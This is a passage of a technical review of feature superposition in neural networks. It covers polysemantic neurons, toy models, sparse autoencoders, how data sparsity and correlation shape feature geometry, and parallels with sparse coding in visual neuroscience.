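# Feature Superposition in Text, Image, Audio and Multimodal Networks

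## What the superposition hypothesis claims

The superposition hypothesis holds that layers in trained neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French". If each feature needed its own number, a layer of 1,000 numbers could represent at most 1,000 features. According to the hypothesis, networks exceed this limit by representing features as overlapping directions in the space of activations, and the overlap does little damage because only a few features are present in any one input.

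The hypothesis comes from interpretability research, which studies a network's internals to learn what it computes. If it is true, a single neuron (one position in the list of activations, usually with its own nonlinear function) is a poor unit of study, because its activity mixes several features. Researchers then need a way to separate the features, and most have used sparse autoencoders, a method that largely relies on the hypothesis being true. Most of the evidence comes from language models, although the best-known early example was an image classifier.

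### Neurons with several meanings

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Many neurons had a clear meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle, but others did not. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle property, the researchers looked at images optimised to excite the neuron. They found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a computation much harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

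Other researchers had also found neurons that respond to several kinds of input. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists reports from vision models going back to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. It also cites Geva and colleagues, who counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a language-model neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

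Olah and colleagues added a hint about the cause. In one middle layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, this mixing is hard to explain as an inability to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues named it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They presented this interpretation as a belief, and it concerned one circuit in one network.

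The term "superposition" had appeared a few years earlier in work on word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie" would combine those for the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening, each weighted by how often the word has that sense. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, trained new embeddings, and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a common type of embedding, the cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. They then recovered senses without labels by sparse coding, a method that rebuilds each word vector from a few directions in a shared set of about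 2,000. The parallel with neurons is close but not exact, because a word's vector averages over all its uses, whereas a network's activations change with each input and combine the features present at that moment.

### Features as directions

The superposition hypothesis rests on a simple model of what activations are. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents d features. On a given input, feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and it has a fixed direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers. The activation vector h is then

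h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations approximately obey this equation. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be a plain sum. The feature values themselves can be complicated functions of the input, as "contains a dog" is of the pixels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect features to be represented this way. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

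Papers differ in what they mean by the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the name only for the equation, applied to a stated list of properties. A network with ten features along ten perpendicular axes satisfies this definition. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds three formal conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions; the largest overlap between any two unit-length directions stays below a small bound; and at most k features are nonzero at once, with k far below the total. With these conditions, the hypothesis already includes superposition. The looser definition is better for testing because it allows researchers to test whether features are directions separately from how many features there are.

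Neither version settles what counts as a feature, so any count of features depends on the definition used. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered including only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a network discovers that people do not yet understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

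### Overlap is not enough

Five arrows drawn on a sheet of paper must overlap, but this alone does not make them a useful code. Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set. And there must be a decoder, some function from activations back to feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains:

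R² = 1 − (average squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect readout scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition and adds a ratio, the number of features that one decoder can recover at once divided by the number of dimensions. Only a ratio above 1 shows that a layer represents more features than could all be at right angles to one another.

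The definition deliberately refers to directions rather than neurons, because a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, one neuron each, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons hold (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they look polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because their directions are still perpendicular and rotating back restores the original activations.

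Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance during training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which several features fall on the same neuron at random initialisation and stay there, even though the network has ample room. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from lack of room and how much from causes like these. Polysemanticity, which first suggested the superposition hypothesis, is therefore rather weak evidence for it.

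### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition fits on one line. Let two features take the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and give them opposite directions in a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. To read them back, use the ReLU, a function found in many networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The readout of the first feature is ReLU(h) and that of the second is ReLU(−h). If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, there are four cases:

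| Features present | h | Readout (f₁, f₂) | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0), correct | 90.25% |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0), correct | 4.75% |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1), correct | 4.75% |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0), wrong | 0.25% |

The readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and leave the same zero as an empty input. If each feature is present with probability p, this happens on p² of inputs, or 0.25% for p = 5%. Among the inputs that contain a given feature, the readout misses it 5% of the time. The result is similar for graded values. If the features have values 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5, and the readout understates the larger feature and misses the smaller one.

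The ReLU explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance (its R²), which is about 95% at p = 5% and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, explains at most half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. This is because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h, and scaling h cannot separate their contributions. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 5%, it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is present and −0.45 when only the second is, though the correct values are 1 and 0. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low probe score does not prove a feature is absent.

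Sharing the dimension reduces error only if the features are rare enough. The network could instead use its one dimension for the first feature and always treat the second as absent, which gives an average squared error of p. The shared code has an error of 2p², because both readouts are wrong when both features are present. At p = 5%, the shared code's error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the alternative, and its advantage disappears at p = 50%. If the alternative outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of treating it as absent, the advantage disappears at p = 1/3. These figures assume that the features occur independently, which real features seldom do.

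### Toy models

The example shows that such a code would work but leaves open whether training would find it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it would, using small networks and synthetic data. Each input x was a list of n numbers, one per feature, and each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed x to m numbers, h = Wx, and then computed ReLU(Wᵀh + b) as its reconstruction of x. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, the readout uses those same directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The training loss was the squared error, weighted more heavily for more important features. Because the researchers had defined the features themselves, they could tell from W which ones the network kept and which directions it assigned them.

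With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four as two pairs of opposites, using the code from the previous example twice. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

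Without the ReLU, the same network never did this at any level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by two competing terms in the loss. Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature, but its overlap with the others adds interference to their readouts. In a linear network, this interference always raises the loss at least as much as representing the extra feature lowers it. The ReLU changes the balance because, when only one feature is active, it sets any negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive interference as well. Opposite directions produce only negative interference, which would explain why pairs of opposites appear first.

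In networks with two features and one dimension, the researchers varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features. The best solution switched abruptly between dropping one feature and storing both in opposite directions. They also computed the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, which is one half for a feature in an opposite pair and two fifths for one of five features arranged in a pentagon. In larger networks, the values for individual features clustered at such fractions.

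These experiments showed that superposition can occur in a trained network and that sparsity causes it. They are much weaker evidence about networks in practical use, because the experimenters built sparse, independent features into the data. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that sparsity can help find them. Superposition does more good than harm only if features are sparse, so one can search for a set of directions from which every activation vector can be rebuilt using just a few at a time. This problem is called dictionary learning, and neuroscientists had already studied it in connection with vision. The learned set of directions is the dictionary, and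 it is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It works on one activation vector h at a time, normally the vector for one token: a piece of text, an image patch or a short frame of sound. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the steps are these:

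1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from h and takes n weighted sums of the result, where n is usually much larger than the dimension of h. Each sum belongs to one latent, an entry of the SAE's code.
2. A sparsity rule sets most latents to zero. The TopK rule keeps the k largest and discards the rest.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving latent by its own dictionary direction, adds up the results, and restores the offset. This gives the reconstruction ĥ.
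4. The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce it, over a very large number of activation vectors.

Earlier SAEs used a ReLU instead of TopK and added an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the latents' values. The penalty is meant to limit the number of active latents, but it also shrinks every active latent towards zero, and the experimenter has to tune its strength by trial. TopK avoids both problems.

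Two numbers summarise the outcome. L0 is the number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the average activation. There is a trade-off between a low L0 and a high explained variance, because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction.

Researchers quickly applied the method to larger models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a single-layer language model, and Anthropic's summary of that work reports more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest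 dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues used TopK and some changes to the training to reduce the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

The apparent quality of such a dictionary depends heavily on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero.

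A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are the network's features. In the two-feature example, an SAE with two latents and the directions +1 and −1 reconstructs h = f₁ − f₂ perfectly on every input, but its latents don't match the features, since both latents can be zero when both features are present. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct anything by having an entry for every possible activation, but would reveal nothing about structure.

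### Five claims

Saying that a network uses superposition thus makes several claims, and only some of them may be true of a given network. The first three claims below come from Fel and colleagues' three conditions. The fourth comes from the additive model, and the fifth is the working assumption behind SAEs.

1. *There are more features than dimensions.* The size of a dictionary is no evidence for this, because the researcher chooses it. What would count is a set of features, larger than the number of dimensions, that one decoder can read back from the layer.

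2. *Few features are active at once.* L0 needs the same caution, since under TopK it is a setting. A better sign is how fast the explained variance rises as k increases: if a handful of latents captures nearly everything, the activations really are sparse in that dictionary.

3. *The directions are nearly orthogonal.* The usual measure is coherence, the largest overlap between any two unit-length directions in the dictionary. It cannot reach zero once directions outnumber dimensions. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained on an image model, the lowest possible value is about 0.036, so eight features active at full strength could disturb the readout of a ninth by at most 0.29. Far more overlap than that would mean that the network is not simply keeping its features apart. Good spacing does not guarantee recovery either. Three directions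 at 120 degrees in a plane are as spread out as they can be, yet when all three features are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one.

4. *Each feature has one direction.* The alternative is a feature that needs several dimensions, or one that traces a manifold, a curved set of points such as a circle of orientations. A dictionary would cover the circle with many separate latents, and anyone counting latents would then report many features where there is one, so a failure here also spoils the count in the first claim.

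5. *A sparse dictionary can recover the features.* This asks for more than the other four. Shi and colleagues separate reading a feature's value when its direction is known from finding the direction when it is not, and success at the first does not imply success at the second. The mathematical guarantees are also less help than they look. Under suitable conditions, a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input can recover k active features out of d from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(d/k), but an SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a cut-off and has no such guarantee. One modest check is whether a second training run finds the same directions, and Fel and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs often fail it.

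## How sparsity and correlation in the data shape the packing

These five claims depend partly on the data. How often features are present and which of them appear together determine whether representing an extra feature is worth the interference it causes. If text, images and sound differ in these ways, the same kind of network should pack their features differently.

### How often features are present

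The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed in more features as sparsity rose. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in which features are independent, with an average of zero and equal variance. Whether features can share dimensions in this model depends on their kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. Above a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing could begin once it is present on fewer than a third of inputs. The exact threshold depends on that model's loss, but the result suggests that packing depends on a feature's rare large values as well as on how often it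 is zero.

Some features are also much more common than others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a toy model with 10,240 features to study how this affects the loss as the number of dimensions m grows. They controlled the amount of superposition separately, with a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes their lengths towards 1.

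With shrinking, the network kept roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width m would reduce the loss by only 13%.

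When the feature vectors' lengths were pushed towards 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions, which is called strong superposition. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. This is because many directions spread evenly through m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, and the squared error that an active feature causes in the readouts of other features is proportional to this overlap. The rate depended on the data again only when the frequencies fell off steeply.

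Liu and colleagues then compared the prediction with four families of open-weight language models. According to Shi and colleagues, the loss fell with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The comparison treats each token as a feature and uses the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Some overlap is unavoidable there because more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. The result is good evidence that language models give tokens overlapping directions, but much weaker evidence about concepts in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues also caution that a matching exponent does not establish why the loss falls.

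### Interference that helps

When features are correlated, interference can be useful. Prieto and colleagues start from the readout in Elhage and colleagues' toy network:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, and every other active feature adds to it in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ. If the features are independent, this sum carries no information about fᵢ and acts as noise. The network then performs best when it keeps directions at about length 1 and filters out the noise, as in the earlier toy models.

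Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. It can give them the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each readout is then half signal and half interference, and the halves add up to the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

In general, the best such network without a ReLU projects the features onto their top m principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. This reconstruction is exact if the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, meaning that all their variation lies within m dimensions. For features with their averages subtracted, the signal is then ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, and the interference adds the remaining (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ. Real data are only approximately low-rank, so some error remains, and a ReLU can remove part of it.

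Constructive interference also needs smaller weights than filtering. Filtering requires a direction of about length 1 for each of the d features, so the squared lengths sum to about d. When the features are projected onto m components, the squared lengths sum to m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for projection. Weight decay, a common training term that penalises large weights, therefore favours projection.

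This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that weight decay reduced superposition. But their toy features occur independently, so the network can shrink its weights only by dropping some features. When features are correlated, it can also shrink its weights by having them share directions.

Constructive interference also complicates the claim that networks have more features than dimensions. If 12 features vary within only two dimensions, a network can represent all 12 in two dimensions because their values are redundant. The network has 12 features if we count the named properties, or two if we count the independent quantities behind them.

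### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged like the months of the year. For each sample they chose a point on a circle and switched each feature on or off at random, with a higher probability for features near that point. Neighbouring features therefore often appeared together, and opposite ones rarely did. Without a ReLU, the network projected onto the top components at every width. With a ReLU, its solution changed as the number of dimensions grew:

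| Dimensions | Arrangement of the 12 features | Treatment of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle, as in the data | Mostly constructive |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs of opposite directions | The ReLU filters it out |
| 12 | One perpendicular direction each | None remains |

The change at six dimensions makes sense because 12 features form six pairs of opposites, which need exactly six dimensions to avoid interfering with one another. The same data produced very different arrangements at different widths. A difference between an image model and a language model could likewise come from how tightly each has to compress its features, even if their data had similar correlations.

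### Words that appear together

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them occur in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. They call this setting bag-of-words superposition. It ignores word order, but the features are known and their correlations come from real text.

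With 200 dimensions, the network's word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned with weight decay, as the comparison of weights predicts.

In the text, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the top two principal components of the raw month data trace a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned month directions that also form a circle. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" line up with those of the months in which they tend to appear, which helps the network reconstruct the two words. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its readout is about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raise it, and interference improved the readout in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas". If all 12 months are present, their contributions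 nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas".

The network still filters out false positives. It reconstructs the word "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in real contexts but close to zero when the word appears alone, so it depends almost entirely on related words. When those words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppress the false positive.

A word's frequency affects which mechanism it relies on. At a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words from a network with 800 dimensions, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. That is nearly six recoverable words per dimension, though the threshold is lenient. The circle of months is weaker evidence for such packing because, although a linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, there are far fewer months than available dimensions.

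A feature can also have a meaningful position without being readable. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered sensibly, because the network had placed them along directions shared with related words but kept little information specific to each word. A researcher who sees such a cluster in another network should therefore check whether its members can be told apart.

The data's statistics also depend on what counts as one input. When Prieto and colleagues used longer blocks of text, more words were active in each sample, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. A linear decoder could also reproduce more of the network's output. Less sparse data thus went with more constructive interference.

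The main results held on a second text collection, OpenWebText, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. Both tests used networks trained to remember which words occurred, so they do not show whether predicting the next word, the usual training task for language models, produces clusters and circles for the same reason.

### When correlated features move apart

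Correlation does not always bring features together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers on artificial inputs containing evidence for several classes. Each network had to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then identify the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks for each kind of data, computed the cosine similarities between class directions within each network, and correlated these similarities between networks. A correlation of 1 means two training runs produced the same arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections.

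| Correlation in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Neighbours linked around a circle | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With independent inputs, many arrangements work about equally well, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a network reaches. With inputs correlated around the whole circle, far fewer arrangements work well. Adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, therefore transfer between networks more often when inputs are correlated. Attacks designed for one network also worked on another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs and 98% with inputs correlated around the circle.

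The paired classes took perpendicular directions, whereas co-occurring words in the bag-of-words networks often moved closer together. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A classifier has to decide which of two active classes has more evidence, so mixing them can cause errors, while an autoencoder can use one word as evidence for another. The kind of correlation also matters. Prieto and colleagues point out that in Elhage and colleagues' experiments with correlated pairs, the variance stays spread over many components, and projecting onto a few of them would make the members of each pair indistinguishable. Predicting the geometry of two correlated features therefore requires knowing the covariance of the whole set and the training objective.

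### Describing the whole arrangement

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between unrelated features that rarely occur together, from structural interference, which reflects a real relationship such as the order of the weekdays. Its example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. An SAE would return five separate directions, without showing which features form a group.

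To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same when the features are reordered. Its eigenvectors are directions that it only stretches, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. In the example, the eigenvalue is 3/2 for the triangle's plane and 2 for the line, matching the number of features per dimension in each. One can then compute the fraction of any feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace, the set of directions with the same eigenvalue. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere.

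Ivanov and colleagues prove that in toy models that use all their capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace. Real networks may not meet the proof's conditions. Eigenvalues also do not always distinguish groups of features. For example, two triangles in perpendicular planes would both have an eigenvalue of 3/2 and so share one eigenspace.

How much two features interfere depends on how often they are active together, as well as on the geometry of their directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents as the product of the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. If the average product of values is the same, two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that are both active on 0.1%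 of inputs interfere as much as two with an overlap of 0.05 that are both active on 1%.

They trained SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the total squared overlap between dictionary directions rose, while the effective interference peaked early and then fell. Coherence measures only overlap, so it would be a misleading measure of how much the latents interact. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. An interaction counts as "constructive" here if it makes the reconstruction longer, even if that makes it less accurate. This is a narrower meaning than in Prieto and colleagues' work.

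### From text to images and sound

Prieto and colleagues' experiments with realistic data all use text, so their results only suggest predictions for images and sound. If a few principal components capture most of the variation among visual or auditory features, and the network has to compress them heavily, related features should cluster and help to reconstruct one another. If the features are closer to independent, their directions should spread out. The clustered directions found in the image model DINOv2 fit the first case, but clustering alone does not show that co-occurrence caused it.

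Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compressed the final activations into two dimensions. Different runs arranged the classes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and placed cats near dogs. Labels that occur together cannot explain this, because each photograph has only one label. They suggest that classes are placed close together when they are hard for the network to tell apart. When they started from a model already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was near 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied between runs. Visual similarity may therefore shape the geometry of a classifier that still confuses its classes, but this experiment covers only class directions in an artificially narrow layer.

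Costa and Tolooshams report similar patterns of interference in SAEs trained on raw pixels from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The result is therefore about images and the SAE method, not the features inside a vision model.

A test of Liu and colleagues' scaling result on image models must allow for less crowding. Stevinson and colleagues note that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, while the language model Llama 3 8B has over 128,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). This minimum is about 97% of 1/m for Llama's output layer but only about half of 1/m for ResNet-18's, so the 1/m rule is a poorer approximation for ResNet-18.

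Circles in images need care, because they can arise without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, yet the network learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The full network was 98% accurate. Accuracy was 93% when only the directions encoding the map were kept, and 22% when they were removed. The network used the coordinates as quantities in a calculation, which Prieto and colleagues call value coding.

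They propose checking whether the shape matches the pattern in which features occur together. This check may be inconclusive for edge orientations in an image model, because neighbouring orientations can occur together in curved outlines even if the network also uses the angle as a quantity. Removing the directions that encode the angle, as in the city experiment, would at least show whether the network relies on it.

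## Natural images, natural sounds and sparse codes in the brain

Prieto and colleagues could predict how their networks would arrange words because they knew how often each word occurs and which words occur together. Neuroscientists have studied the corresponding statistics of images and sounds for decades to try to explain why sensory neurons respond as they do. In that work, they developed the kind of sparse dictionary that SAEs now learn.

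### Efficient coding

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing little information. This idea is now called the efficient coding hypothesis. Barlow modelled a nerve pathway as F fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent in each of R short intervals per second. If a fibre fires in a fraction p of intervals, the pathway can carry information at a rate of at most

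C = −FR [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Redundancy is the share of this capacity that the messages leave unused. With F and R fixed, a relay can reduce it only by firing less. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average therefore represents common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with many.

Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, which are usually silent, and B almost never fires without A. Silence on both is the most common input, so it produces no output impulses. A alone fires the first output fibre, and A with B fires the second. B alone is the rarest input, so it fires both. The first output fibre therefore fires exactly when A and B differ, so it responds to a relation between the inputs. Barlow predicted that real sensory neurons would also respond to rather complex features.

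The formula also shows why a larger population can carry the same information with sparser firing. A hundred fibres can carry 100 bits per interval only if each fires half the time, which takes an average of 50 impulses. A thousand fibres can carry the same 100 bits if each fires in 1.3% of intervals, which takes an average of 13. Barlow noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have far more cells than incoming fibres, and speculated, "for entertainment only", that a handful of active cells might represent everything an animal perceives at any moment. A writer can evoke a complex scene with a few words from a vocabulary of about 10,000, and the cortex might have a vocabulary of a million cells.

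Dan, Atick and Reid (1996) found some direct evidence for redundancy reduction early in the visual pathway. They showed natural films to cats and recorded from the relay between the eye and the cortex, where responses had lost much of the correlation present in the films. But making responses sparse is a different goal from removing correlations, and it depends on properties of images that correlations do not capture.

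### The statistics of images and words

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, analysed six photographs of outdoor scenes without buildings or roads. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's spatial frequency f is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. In all six photographs, the amplitude of the waves fell roughly as 1/f, so their power fell as 1/f². Because a two-dimensional image has more waves at higher frequencies, the total power between f and 2f is

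∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df = 2πk ln 2

which is the same for every f. Coarse and fine scales thus contribute equally, as one would expect if scenes have the same statistics at any viewing distance. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, called this invariance to scale perhaps their most notable property. Field pointed out that six photographs cannot prove a general law, and that a field of grass or the night sky would not follow it.

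The power spectrum depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. If the waves that make up a photograph are shifted at random, the spectrum stays the same but the edges disappear. To measure the structure that the spectrum does not capture, Field used local filters, each of which responds to one orientation and one range of frequencies in a small part of the image. Field varied the filters' bandwidth and computed how much of the total variance came from the most active 1%, 5% or 20% of them. For nearly all the photographs, this share was highest at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency). Simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to an edge or bar at a particular position and angle, have similar bandwidths.

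The filter responses are therefore heavy-tailed, meaning that most are near zero and a few are very large. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, this property lets features share dimensions. But most of the photographs' pixel variance lies in a few coarse principal components, so a network that has to reproduce pixels from few dimensions can instead keep those components and lose the fine detail. In Field's comparison, principal components use the same small set of coefficients for every image, whereas the local filters are all about equally likely to be active, with a different few active for each image. A network can use constructive interference, which exploits the concentration of variance in a few components, or it can filter out interference, which relies on sparsity. Natural images have both properties, so their statistics alone don't determine which strategy a network will use.

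Word frequencies in text also follow a power law. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the most common word would make up about 9% of a text, the top hundred about 46%, and the rarer half of the vocabulary only about 6%.

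Zipf's law describes how often each item occurs, so it only superficially resembles the image spectrum, which describes how much contrast there is at each scale. If filters at different scales are enlarged copies of one another, their responses have about the same variance, whereas the words in this example differ in frequency by a factor of 50,000. Objects, materials and scenes are better visual counterparts of words. Their frequencies may well be as uneven, but we can't infer that from the 1/f² law.

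### Learning a sparse code for images

Field chose the filters by hand. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a learning algorithm could find similar ones from images alone. They modelled a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, which are small images themselves. (They call this a "linear superposition", but they mean only a sum.) The algorithm minimises

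E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pixels. This term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity spread over many coefficients aᵢ, with λ setting its weight and σ a constant for scale. For S they tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results. Apart from the choice of S, this is the objective of an SAE with an L1 penalty.

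Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm first holds the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients until they settle, following

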